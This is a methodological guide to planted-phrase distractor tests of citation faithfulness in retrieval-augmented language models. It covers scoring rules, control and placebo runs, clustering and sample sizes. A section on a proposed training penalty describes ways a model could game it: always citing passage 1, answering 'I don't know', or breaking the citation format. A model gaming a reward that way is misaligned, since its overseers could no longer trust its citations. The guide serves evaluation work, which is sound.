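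5. Passage 3, from an article on the film, describes how the actor prepared to play the Joker but does not name him. It passes a check for the full claim as it stands, but with "Heath Ledger" added a reader could reasonably connect the name with the role. Reject.
6. Passage 4, the cartoon summary, contains nothing that answers the question, and Ledger's name does not appear in it. Accept.
7. The random draw places the phrase straight after the sentence in which Batman tells Robin to look out for the Joker. "The Joker. Heath Ledger" looks like an identification. Reject, and draw again. The new position falls between two sentences about something else. Accept.
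8. An entailment model and a human reader each compare the doctored passage with the full claim. The passage has no mention of the film and no statement about who plays whom. If both find no support, accept. If either finds partial support, drop the item, because no other passage is left to try.
9. The doctored passage returns to the fourth slot, and the other four keep their text and order. A comparison of the old and new contexts should show two added words and no other change. If it does, accept the item and store the phrase, its position and the slot with it.

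## Scoring the answers and estimating uncertainty

After the model answers the question again with the phrase planted, a program has to find the original claim in the new answer and check which passage the answer cites for it. Choices at this stage can change a published rate by a third or more.

### Finding the claim in a reworded answer

The new answer may word the claim differently, add sentences or leave some out. Khan and Bhuyan therefore look for the sentence that shares the most words with the original claim. Their measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that appear in both sentences divided by the number that appear in either:

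J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the best sentence scores at least 0.3, the program checks whether that sentence cites the doctored passage. This is *claim-aligned scoring*.

The claim "Heath Ledger plays the Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight" has nine distinct words, since "the" occurs twice. The table compares the claim with four sentences, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The top sentence is the model's real second answer, and the others are invented.

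| Sentence in the new answer | Words in both | Words in either | Similarity | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath Ledger plays the Joker in Batman The Dark Knight | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | Yes |
| The Joker was played by Heath Ledger | 4 | 12 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Jack Nicholson plays the Joker in Batman | 5 | 11 | 0.45 | Yes |
| It was Heath Ledger | 2 | 11 | 0.18 | No |

The sentence about Jack Nicholson concerns a different actor and film, yet it scores higher than a fair rewording of the claim. The correct answer "It was Heath Ledger" fails. The rule probably works better in practice than in these examples, because models often repeat their earlier sentence almost word for word. A tester can still catch most errors by reading the cases that score near the threshold, or by having an entailment model check that the matched sentence makes the original claim.

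*Cited-anywhere scoring* skips the matching and records a failure whenever the answer cites the doctored passage. It can't miss a reworded claim, but it also counts correct citations as failures. For example, the new answer might name Ledger and cite passage 1, then add that the Joker appears in a Batman cartoon and cite passage 4, the doctored cartoon summary. This method would record a failure even though passage 4 supports the added sentence.

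Longer answers give the looser rule more chances to count citations of the doctored passage for claims other than the one under test. On Natural Questions, Khan and Bhuyan's baseline model made about 1.2 claims per scorable answer, and the looser rule raised its rate from 14.0% to 17.8%. On RAGTruth, whose passages come from the web, the model made about three claims per answer, and the rate rose from 2.9% to 7.1%. The looser rule is useless when the original answer already cited the passage for another claim. In 69 such cases from Natural Questions, the baseline cited the doctored passage somewhere in 58 answers, but for the claim under test in only 9. Claim-aligned scoring is the better main measure, and the looser count is mainly useful for checking how many reworded claims the matching might have missed.

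### Which cases to divide by

Wallat and colleagues discarded every case in which the original statement did not reappear. This shrinks the denominator without changing the numerator, so it can only raise the rate. The table shows their results with and without those cases.

| Passage that received the phrase | Rate where the statement reappeared | Rate over all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 116/936 = 12.4% | 116/1,344 = 8.6% |
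| Relevant but uncited | 273/476 = 57.4% | 273/702 = 38.9% |
| Cited elsewhere | 290/525 = 55.2% | 290/829 = 35.0% |

The headline figure falls from 57% to 39% with the larger denominator, but the comparison between types of passage hardly changes. The rate for relevant but uncited passages is 4.6 times the rate for random ones with the smaller denominator and 4.5 times with the larger.

It is reasonable to discard cases in which the model doesn't repeat the claim, since they leave no citation to compare. Counting them also makes a model that rewrites its answers a lot look harder to fool than it is. Suppose two models each cite the doctored passage half the time when they repeat a claim, but one repeats 90% of its claims and the other 50%. Their rates over all cases would be 45% and 25%, although they are equally easy to fool.

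Khan and Bhuyan keep every case because the four planted words appear in 60–74% of answers even without planting, so their appearance shows only that the model repeated itself. That is true, but it doesn't show that discarding the cases where the words are missing distorts the rate. Command R+ repeated its statements in 63–70% of cases with the phrase planted, about the same range. This weakly suggests that planting may have little effect on whether the words appear, since the comparison is between different models and phrases.

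A stronger reason to keep every case is that researchers distort their estimates when they condition on something the experiment could have changed, as Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. Planting a phrase could change whether the claim reappears, in either direction. The model might pick up the name from the doctored passage and give an answer it would otherwise have missed, or the odd phrase might make it less likely to answer. The cases kept would then depend partly on the planting, and might differ from those kept in a control run, which uses the same context with only the phrase removed. If they differ, subtracting one rate from the other compares different sets of claims.

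To estimate the phrase's effect, the tester should divide by all cases. The rate among repeated claims is still useful for describing how the model cites when it repeats itself. Readers can calculate both rates if a paper reports the number of cases, the number in which the claim reappeared and the number that cited the doctored passage.

Even the rate over the full denominator depends on the matching, because it counts the 226 relevant but uncited cases in which the statement did not reappear as cases where the model did not cite the doctored passage. If all 226 were reworded claims that did cite it, the rate would be 499/702, or 71%. That is very unlikely, but a range of 39% to 71% is a good reason to read some of the unmatched answers.

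### One citation or several

Command R+ could cite several passages for the same words, so it could add the Nixon speech to its two good citations for "Carl Weathers". Under Khan and Bhuyan's one-citation rule, the doctored passage counts only if it replaces the one the model originally cited.

Rates from the two formats are not comparable. Wallat and colleagues' 57% combines additions with displacements, while Khan and Bhuyan's 14% contains only displacements, so the gap between them doesn't show that Command R+ is the worse model. (They also used different rules for choosing the phrase.)

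The single-citation format may push the rate up, because the model has to cite something for every sentence, including any it wrote from memory. For those sentences, it may well choose a passage that contains its own words. Wallat and colleagues argue that a faithful model should leave such a sentence uncited or name its own memory as the source. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt allows neither, so the model can avoid citing a passage only by answering "I don't know" to the whole question. The single-citation rate is therefore not a safe lower bound, even though the model has to choose the doctored passage over one that supports the claim.

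Tests of how a deployed system behaves should keep its citation format. If that format allows several citations per claim, testers can record separately whether each claim still cites its original source and whether it now cites the doctored passage. The share of claims that dropped the original source and added the doctored passage is the closest equivalent to a single-citation rate, though the two differ because a model allowed several citations could have cited both passages.

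### Questions that drop out

Many questions never produce a claim to test. Khan and Bhuyan prompt the model to reply "I don't know" if the passages don't contain the answer, and they discard any answer with a formatting error. The table covers their baseline and Search-R1, a search agent that other researchers trained from the same model.

| Model and dataset | Questions | "I don't know" | Format error | Scorable answers | Claims |
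|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, Natural Questions | 499 | 149 | 35 | 315 | 371 |
| Search-R1, Natural Questions | 499 | 208 | 53 | 238 | 281 |
| Baseline, RAGTruth | 500 | 86 | 123 | 291 | 874 |
| Search-R1, RAGTruth | 500 | 127 | 139 | 234 | 705 |

On Natural Questions, the baseline gave scorable answers to 63% of the questions, compared with 48% for Search-R1. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that if Search-R1 gave no scorable answer to the questions that are hardest to cite sources for, its rate would look better than it should. They see no sign of this in their data. A tester can reduce the problem by also comparing the models on only the questions where both gave scorable answers.

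Discarding a whole answer for one bad sentence also removes long answers more often than short ones. If each sentence independently had a 5% chance of breaking the format, this rule would remove 5% of one-sentence answers and 26% of six-sentence answers. This may be why the baseline lost 30% of its answers on RAGTruth and only 10% on Natural Questions. Khan and Bhuyan discard the whole answer because keeping part of it would make it unclear which citation belongs to which claim. That is a fair reason, but their RAGTruth rate therefore describes shorter answers than the model usually gives.

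These losses happen in the clean run, before anyone plants a phrase, so they limit which questions the rate describes but can't bias the comparison between the planted and control runs. But the planted phrase may itself cause an "I don't know" in the planted run. The tester should keep those answers in the denominator, count them as not citing the doctored passage, and report how often they occur.

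### Why to resample questions and not claims

Claims from the same answer share a question, a set of passages and a single run of the model. If the model handles one of them badly, it may handle the others badly too, and treating them as independent can make a result look more certain than it is. Khan and Bhuyan had up to seven claims from a single question. They calculate their 95% confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which works as follows:

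1. Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some questions will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims from each drawn question together, along with their planted and control results.
3. Calculate the rate on this new set.
4. Repeat the process 2,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the rates as the ends of the interval.

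How much clustering affects the standard error depends on how alike the claims in the same cluster are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors with and without an adjustment for clustering. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted error was about three times as large as the unadjusted one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

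The *design effect*, D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ, gives a rough advance estimate of how much the correlation between claims from the same question reduces the effective sample size. Here b is the number of claims per question and ρ is that correlation. With three claims per question and a correlation of 0.5, D is 2, so 800 claims carry about as much information as 400 independent ones.

Resampling by question made almost no difference in Khan and Bhuyan's own data. Their interval for the baseline on RAGTruth is 1.8% to 3.9%, while the ordinary formula for a proportion, which treats all 864 tested claims as independent, gives 1.8% to 4.0%. On Natural Questions the two methods also agree to within about a third of a percentage point. Whether one claim's citation moved seems to be only weakly related to whether others in the same answer did, at least for this model. Other models may behave differently,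 and resampling by question is easy to do. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that does it from a table with one row per result.

Many claims drawn from a few questions are still a small sample. *GYROval* (2026), a paper about measuring cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that standard methods tend to underestimate the error when there are fewer than about 50 clusters. In three of their four datasets, Khan and Bhuyan's tests on passages cited elsewhere drew on only 13 to 43 questions, and they say they would not defend the intervals for those datasets.

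Comparisons between two models are more precise when both answer the same questions. Miller recommends taking the difference between the models on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. If each model's rate has a standard error of 2 points and their results are correlated at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 if the tester ignores the pairing. In a distractor test each model makes its own claims, so the tester has to pair the results by question.

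### How many claims a comparison needs

Suppose a tester wants to tell a model with a rate of 14% from one with a rate of 7%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For independent claims, the standard formula gives the number needed from each model:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

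Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, 0.105. The numerator is (0.850 + 0.362)², or 1.469, and the denominator is 0.07², or 0.0049, so n is about 300 per group. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives a version of the formula that returns the total for both groups, about 600 here, which is easy to mistake for the number in each.

Detecting smaller differences requires far more claims. The last column of the table assumes three claims per question with a correlation of 0.2 among them, which gives a design effect of 1.4.

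| Rates to tell apart | Independent claims per model | Claims per model when they cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 14% and 7% | 300 | 420 |
| 14% and 10% | 1,035 | 1,450 |
| 14% and 12% | 4,440 | 6,210 |

Khan and Bhuyan say their samples gave them 80% power to detect a difference of about 7 points, which fits the top row. They accept that they could easily have missed a 2-point shift.

The tester also has to allow for questions that drop out. At the yields in Khan and Bhuyan's data, the tester would need about 400 Natural Questions items to get 300 claims from the baseline and about 530 to get 300 from Search-R1. Screening passages for support, which Khan and Bhuyan did not do, would raise both numbers.

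### Noise from generating the answer again

All of these calculations account only for uncertainty from which questions and claims were sampled. A model can also give a different citation when it answers the same question from the same passages again. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, measured how often this happens. They had an agent built on GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions using its own web searches, and saved the full transcripts. They then changed one detail of a saved transcript and had the model generate only the final answer again, at a temperature of 0.2, which allows a little randomness.

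The experiment used pairs of pages that the same search had returned and that both supported the same fact, so the model could properly cite either one. It therefore measures which page the model cites and how stable that choice is, rather than whether the citation is faithful.

In the original transcripts, the model cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a search and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place, a gap of 42.3 points. Most of this gap presumably arose because search engines put better pages first. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the two pages in a pair and left the rest of the order unchanged, the higher position raised the chance of a citation by only 7.9 points (95% interval 1.1 to 14.9). In a further 56 pairs, the higher position made no difference on average (0.0 points, interval −5.4 to 5.4).

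The comparison is a little unfair, because the 42.3-point gap spans four places, while the swapped pages were about two places apart on average. Half the gap, about 21 points, would be a fairer comparison. That is still well above 7.9 points, so the conclusion holds. It also fits the earlier explanation of why Command R+ cited its first passage more than twice as often as its fifth.

The 7.9-point result also shows the danger of calculating many rates and picking one afterwards. Its interval excludes zero, but it was one of 16 secondary tests, and its p-value was 0.35 after correction for multiple testing. A distractor test with three types of passage, two scoring rules and two denominators yields 12 rates per model. Khan and Bhuyan sensibly wrote down their main measure before running the scoring program.

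To measure the noise, Selvam and Ghosh generated 120 of the answers again without changing anything. In 18 cases (15%), only one of the two answers cited the page they were tracking. They estimate that this randomness accounted for 45% of the variance in the effects they measured from single answers.

If the doctored passage in a distractor test supports nothing in the answer, far fewer than 15% of citations should move to it by chance. In Selvam and Ghosh's test, both pages supported the fact, so the model had good reason to cite either. A control run can measure the actual rate.

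Generating each answer several times and averaging the scores reduces noise. If randomness in generation accounts for 45% of the variance, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 26%, while doubling the number of questions would narrow it by 29%. But new questions need new passages and new screening, so a few repeats may be less work. The tester should average the repeats for each claim before calculating any interval, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

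Khan and Bhuyan avoid the randomness by having the model always choose its most probable next token. This makes a test easy to repeat, but Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. For example, suppose that under its normal settings a model cites the doctored passage 40% of the time and the true source 60% of the time. If it always took the likelier option, it would never cite the doctored passage, and the test would miss the problem. If the percentages were reversed, it would cite the doctored passage every time.

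Such settings don't always produce identical answers either. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, describe an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. All 1,000 matched once the lab changed the software so that results no longer depended on how the server grouped requests. A tester using a hosted model usually can't make that change, but can send a sample of the clean prompts twice and count how many citations differ.

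## Adding a control run, and the rates that remain

A model might have cited the doctored passage even without the planted phrase, and the raw rates Wallat and colleagues reported include any such cases.

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan published a version of the test with a control run, which removes only the phrase. They subtract one rate from the other:

attributable rate = share of claims citing the doctored passage in the planted run − share citing it in the control run

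Both shares cover the same claims and use the same scoring rule. If 20 of 100 claims cite the doctored passage when it contains the phrase, and 5 cite it when it doesn't, the attributable rate is 15 percentage points.

### One base model and three search agents

Khan and Bhuyan wanted to know whether training a model to give correct answers also makes its citations more faithful. They compared a baseline, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other groups had trained from the same weights by reinforcement learning. During training, the model searches, reasons and answers, and a program rewards it when the final answer matches a reference. R-Search also earns credit for steps along its search. None of the three rewards depends on which passage the model cites.

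Since all four models started from the same weights, differences between them can't come from their architecture or original training data. The researchers also turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages, each about 100 tokens long, which BM25 had retrieved for the question. All four used the same one-citation prompt and always chose the most probable next token.

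Besides Natural Questions and RAGTruth, the researchers used 500 questions each from QAMPARI and HAGRID. QAMPARI questions have many answers spread over several paragraphs, and HAGRID questions are information-seeking. All the datasets except RAGTruth draw on Wikipedia. The experiment ran on Kaggle's free GPUs and produced 36,690 scored records, half planted and half control.

### What the control run gives for each kind of passage

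For an uncited passage, a tester can work out the control rate without running anything. The planted context differs from the clean one only by the four added words, so removing them restores the clean context exactly. With the same prompt and no randomness, the model should then repeat its clean answer. The tester picked this passage because the clean answer did not cite it, so the control rate is zero. On Natural Questions, the baseline cited the doctored passage for 52 of 371 claims:

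52/371 − 0/371 = 14.0% − 0% = +14.0 points

Khan and Bhuyan write that their measurements agree with this prediction. The agreement is not independent evidence, because they made fresh control runs only for foreign passages. For uncited passages they rescored the clean answers, so this control would not reveal whether their software sometimes gave different answers to identical prompts.

A foreign passage needs a real control run because the tester changes both the passage and the phrase. Khan and Bhuyan ran 7,625 controls across four models, which cited the foreign passage in 17 of them, or 0.2%. The baseline's largest correction was on HAGRID, where it cited the foreign passage for 37 of 433 claims with the phrase and 4 without it. Subtracting the control lowers that rate from 8.5% to 7.6%. On average, 97% of the raw rate remained after subtraction. This suggests that few of Command R+'s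 citations of passages like the Nixon speech were caused by the foreign passage alone, although a model that can cite several passages at once may add stray citations more freely.

For a passage that the answer already cites for another claim, the control rate depends on the scoring rule. Under cited-anywhere scoring it is 100%, because the tester picked a passage that the clean answer cites. In 58 of the baseline's 69 such cases on Natural Questions, the planted answer still cited the passage:

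58/69 − 69/69 = 84.1% − 100% = −15.9 points

The negative number means that 11 answers stopped citing the passage after the phrase was added. It doesn't show that the model is faithful, because with the control at 100%, the attributable rate cannot be positive, even for a model that cites every matching passage.

The table shows the baseline's results on Natural Questions, including the same 69 items under claim-aligned scoring.

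| Passage that received the phrase | Scoring | Planted run | Control run | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited | Claim-aligned | 52/371 | 0/371 | +14.0 points |
| From another question | Claim-aligned | 40/371 | 0/371 | +10.8 points |
| Cited elsewhere | Cited-anywhere | 58/69 | 69/69 | −15.9 points |
| Cited elsewhere | Claim-aligned | 9/69 | 0/69 | +13.0 points |

### Whether the control refutes the first experiment's 55%

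On the four datasets, the baseline's raw rates for passages cited elsewhere ranged from 79% to 90% under cited-anywhere scoring. Khan and Bhuyan warn that a paper could present such rates as proof of widespread post-rationalization, when they only reflect how the tester chose the passages. The same flaw does not necessarily explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for this type of passage.

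Wallat and colleagues counted a citation only when the model attached it to the statement they had planted, so the control rate for their 290 out of 525 is not 100%. When Khan and Bhuyan scored their own items by claim, the control rate fell to nearly zero and the attributable rates were clearly positive: 13.0 points on Natural Questions, 13.0 on QAMPARI, 19.7 on HAGRID and 10.6 on RAGTruth. Only the RAGTruth figure comes from enough questions to be reliable (95% interval 7.9 to 13.5).

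The appropriate control rate to compare with the 55% is unknown and may be above zero. Command R+ tags short phrases with citations, so a name that appears twice in an answer can have different citations each time. A program looking for the planted statement might then find the wrong occurrence. Something similar happened in 6 of Khan and Bhuyan's control records, all from RAGTruth answers that contained the same sentence twice. Such mix-ups are probably more common with two-word names than with whole sentences, but they would have to be very common to explain most of the 55%.

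### The rates for uncited passages

The table gives the baseline's claim-aligned rate on each dataset and the difference between each agent's rate and the baseline's.

| Dataset | Baseline rate (95% interval) | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (10.4 to 17.8) | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (6.2 to 12.0) | +4.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (11.8 to 18.2) | −0.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
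| RAGTruth | 2.9% (1.8 to 3.9) | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

Khan and Bhuyan write in their abstract that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. That matches the rates on Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is about one in eleven. They also repeat the mistake in the first experiment's abstract by presenting a rate measured with planted documents as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

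All four models have a much lower rate on RAGTruth than on the other datasets. This could be partly because RAGTruth's longer answers are harder to match with the original claim. But under cited-anywhere scoring, which needs no matching, the baseline's rate on RAGTruth was still only 7.1%, compared with 13.2% to 17.8% on the other datasets. Khan and Bhuyan can't say whether the web text or the longer answers matter more. They advise against quoting a rate from one dataset as a property of the model, which seems right when the rate varies fivefold.

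The rates for foreign passages were lower than those for uncited ones in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but not by much. On Natural Questions, the baseline's rates were 10.8% for foreign passages and 14.0% for uncited ones. The gap was larger in the first experiment, where Command R+ cited relevant passages more than four times as often as random ones. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, including where the foreign passage was placed and how many citations the model could give.

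The choice of phrase is another possible explanation. Wallat and colleagues mostly planted short concepts such as a name, while the four-word rule often picks up words from the question too. Planting "Weathers played Apollo Creed" in the Nixon speech, for example, would add the name of the character the question asks about. If models check for a name shared by the passage and the question, as van Dort and Heuss found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, such a phrase would make even an unrelated passage look relevant. Running both rules on the same model would test this.

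### Whether training on correct answers helped

Khan and Bhuyan subtract the base model's attributable rate from each agent's. A negative difference would mean that training made the citations harder to move. Eight of the 12 differences in the table are positive, and none of the four negative ones is statistically significant. The researchers conclude that rewarding correct answers leaves citation faithfulness unchanged.

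The data don't show that training left the rates "exactly" unchanged. On Natural Questions, the 95% interval for Search-R1's difference from the baseline runs from −6.9 to +4.2 points, so training could have cut the baseline's 14.0% rate almost in half. For ReSearch on QAMPARI, the drop could be as large as 5.1 points, from a rate of 9.1%. The samples were large enough to reliably detect only changes of at least 7 points, so the tests could have missed even a large improvement, such as a drop from 14.0% to 8%. Khan and Bhuyan also call the result a bounded null, which is a better description.

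RAGTruth had the most claims and the narrowest intervals. A rate of 2.9% could not have fallen by 7 points, but the intervals also exclude much smaller drops. The largest drop inside the interval is 0.5 points for Search-R1 and 0.7 for ReSearch, so neither agent's rate is likely to have fallen by more than about a quarter.

The only significant difference was an increase on RAGTruth, where R-Search cited the doctored passage for 52 of 879 claims, compared with 25 of 864 for the baseline. This is a difference of +3.0 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 4.8 and a p-value of 0.002. The p-value accounts for the three comparisons on RAGTruth but not the nine on the other datasets. Accounting for all 12 would raise it to roughly 0.008, which is still small.

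R-Search was also above the baseline on the other three datasets, but the same two models produced all four results, so the results are not independent. The effect also weakens when the scoring or the passages change. With cited-anywhere scoring, the difference on RAGTruth shrinks to +2.3 points and is no longer significant (p = 0.224). With foreign passages, R-Search was higher on three of the four datasets, and the smallest p-value was 0.063.

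There may also be a selection effect. R-Search gave scorable answers to 346 RAGTruth questions and the baseline to 291, so R-Search's rate includes at least 55 questions that the baseline's does not.

The experiment also provides little evidence of how these agents behave in normal use. Their developers trained them to search over several turns in a special tagged format, but in the test they received five passages and had to answer straight away. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the baseline, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. Its training data also included Natural Questions, but not the other three datasets. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that letting the agents search might change the result.

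The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the baseline had no further training at all, while the agents were trained on search tasks with reinforcement learning. Khan and Bhuyan say the most useful follow-up would be to train a model on the same data without reinforcement learning. Still, a large improvement in citations would have been surprising, since the reward did not depend on them.

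### Penalizing moved citations during training

Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test during training, though they have not tried it. After the model answers a question, the training program would copy a phrase from the answer into an uncited passage and ask the question again. If the model then cited that passage instead, it would lose some of its reward. The penalty would take little compute because it needs no second model to act as a judge.

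The model might learn to avoid the penalty without citing more faithfully. A model that always cited passage 1 would never lose reward, because the phrase goes only into uncited passages. A model could also reply "I don't know" or break the citation format, which would leave no claim to test. And if the phrase always went at the end of a passage, the model might only learn to ignore odd fragments there.

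The model could also learn to check passages properly before citing them, while still answering from memory. Readers would then see fewer incorrect citations, but the citations would still not be faithful. The same test would no longer be a good independent measure of whatever the model learned.

Always citing passage 1 would fail against a reward that checks what the cited passages contain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes such a reward for search agents, in which a language model judges whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. The judge also penalizes irrelevant citations, so the agent can't gain by citing everything. Like any support check, this reward would not detect when the agent answered from memory. Combining it with the planting penalty would at least block the easiest way to game each one.

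*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, a training framework called VERITAS that rewards Search-R1 for reasoning faithfully from the information it retrieves. This is closer to what a citation is meant to show, because it concerns how the model reached its answer. But as Khan and Bhuyan point out, an agent can reason faithfully from its passages and still put the wrong citation number after a sentence.

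### A placebo phrase

The control run shows what happens when the phrase is absent, but not whether the citation moved because the phrase matched the answer or because any added text would have moved it. Four unrelated words at the end of a passage might draw the model's attention to it, or disturb the answer enough to change a close choice between two passages. The attributable rate includes both the effect of the match and the effect of adding text.

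A *placebo phrase* would separate them. It has the same length but does not match the answer, and it is added to the same passage in the same position. For the Joker question, the tester could add "Carl Weathers" to the cartoon summary instead of "Heath Ledger". Both are two-word names of actors, but Weathers is unrelated to the question.

Suppose the model cites the doctored passage for 14% of claims with the real phrases, 3% with placebos and none with no added text. The effect of matching words would then be 11 points, and the effect of adding any text would be 3. (These numbers are invented. There appears to be no published distractor test with a placebo phrase.)

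Khan and Bhuyan's results suggest how large the second effect could be. Where the answer already cited the doctored passage for another claim, planting four words made the baseline drop that citation in 11 of 69 answers on Natural Questions and 65 of 623 on RAGTruth. Word matching is unlikely to explain why a model would stop citing a passage, so the added text seems to disturb answers fairly often.

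Most of these disturbances would not move a citation to the doctored passage. If they moved 16% of the tested citations and spread them evenly over the other four passages, about 4% of claims would cite the doctored one. The 4% is probably too high, because some of the 11 answers may have dropped a whole sentence instead of just moving its citation. In the control for foreign passages, the models cited only 0.2% of them, which suggests a much smaller effect. But those passages were about a different subject, and a disturbed citation is more likely to move to an uncited passage on the right subject. Matching words therefore probably explain most of the 14.0%, though nobody has measured how much.

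Related experiments already use matched comparisons. For each document that answered a question, van Dort and Heuss made an irrelevant one with the same sentence structure, the same type of fact, and names with the same number of tokens. Length and layout therefore could not explain differences in the model's behaviour.

A placebo can also change the explanation of a result. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model solved problems less accurately after reading a long prompt of proposed solutions than when it started afresh. The proposed solutions lowered accuracy by about 12 points, and solutions to unrelated problems, in a prompt of similar length, lowered it by 16.4 points. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so the harm did not seem to depend on the solutions being relevant, as one would expect if they were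 misleading the model.

That experiment also shows that a placebo can affect the model's answers. When the model was given the unrelated solutions, 104 of its 192 wrong answers matched an answer to one of the other problems. A model that sees "Carl Weathers" in the cartoon summary might likewise answer that he played the Joker. The tester should record such answers separately, because in those cases the phrase changed the answer as well as the citation.

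Testers can easily get placebos by swapping phrases between questions, so that each question's real phrase serves as a placebo for another. The placebos then match the real phrases in length and style on average, and no one has to invent text. The tester should reject any swap that puts a plausible answer, or a word from the claim or question, into the passage. The extra run is practical for uncited passages because the ordinary control takes no extra computation when the model's output never varies.

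### When the model's output varies

The zero control for uncited passages is valid only if the model gives the same answer every time. Many deployed models don't, and using the clean run as the control for those models creates a bias.

Suppose a model cites passage 4 for a certain claim in one run out of ten, regardless of what anyone adds to the passage. The model happens not to cite it in the clean run, so the tester selects passage 4 as uncited and plants the phrase there. The model will still cite it 10% of the time in the planted run. If the tester uses the clean run as the control, the control rate is zero and the attributable rate is 10 points, even though the phrase had no effect. In a fresh control run, the model would also cite passage 4 about 10% of the time, so the difference would correctly average zero.

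The run used to select the passage therefore can't also serve as the control. After choosing the passage, the tester has to run the clean context again, preferably several times, and score the new answers.

The same problem affects the proposed training penalty. Reinforcement learning usually samples the model's answers with some randomness, so training would sometimes penalize the model for a citation that moved by chance. Switching off the randomness for the test could avoid this, as could adding a fresh control run, which would take more compute.

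Companies can also change a hosted model without notice, as Selvam and Ghosh warn. If a tester does all the planted runs one week and all the controls the next, a change in between would look like an effect of the phrase. Alternating the two kinds of run avoids this.

### Larger and closed models

There appears to be no published planted-phrase test on a larger or closed model released in 2026. The two planting experiments used Command R+ and models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all well behind the best models now available. Newer models might resist the phrase because they read passages more carefully. They also remember more facts, so they have more chances to answer from memory and look for a source afterwards. The existing rates don't show which tendency is stronger.

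The nearest result on a larger model comes from a different kind of test. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B answered 200 yes-or-no questions from sets of documents and was asked to name the document whose removal would change its decision most. The researchers then removed the documents one at a time and measured how much the probability of "yes" changed. The model named the right document for only 26% of the questions.

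This suggests that a larger model can also be poor at reporting which documents influenced it. But the test is harsh when several documents have almost equal influence, because naming the second most influential one counts as a complete failure. Ranking influences is also a different task from citing a source for a sentence.

Anyone who runs the planting test on a closed model will probably lose some answers to formatting errors. When Selvam and Ghosh gave their saved transcripts to Grok 4.3, only 44.7% of its first responses followed the required citation format. A small trial on clean contexts would show how many questions the full test needs to make up for these losses.

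## Using whole misleading documents

A planted phrase, such as an actor's name at the end of a Nixon speech, is easy to control but looks like a mistake. Real searches instead return fluent passages that share words with the question or answer but may lack the needed fact. A model could ignore planted phrases and still cite such passages, so a low rate of citing planted phrases in a test may not carry over to normal use.

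In real collections, shared wording can be a poor guide to the right source. *LegalPincite* (Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza, 2026) builds a search dataset from judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A paragraph and the source it cites typically share fewer than half of their distinct words. The smaller of the two test collections has 471,843 candidate paragraphs, many of which could be strong distractors.

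A tester can instead find or write a complete distractor document to see how a system handles realistic search results. A planted phrase is better for working out why a citation moved, because the planted and control runs differ by only a few words. Whole documents differ in many ways, so the control has to be another document that resembles the distractor in everything except the feature under test.

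The table gives an invented example of each main type, for the claim that the capital of Germany is Berlin.

| Type of distractor | Example | Main risk to check for |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Emperor penguins breed during the Antarctic winter. | It is on the right topic by chance |
| Same topic | Germany has sixteen federal states. | It supports the claim further down |
| Same words, different meaning | Berlin banks lend capital to firms across Germany. | A reader could still infer the claim |
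| Right kind of fact, wrong entity | Berlin was the capital of Prussia. | The fact also holds for the right entity |

### Where the method comes from

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models that answered questions by picking out words from a single Wikipedia paragraph. They added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. Their main method had four steps:

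1. Change the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
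4. Have five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

A program then tried the surviving sentences on the model and kept the most damaging one. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a model correctly answered John Elway, but it changed its answer to Jeff Dean when the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the paragraph.

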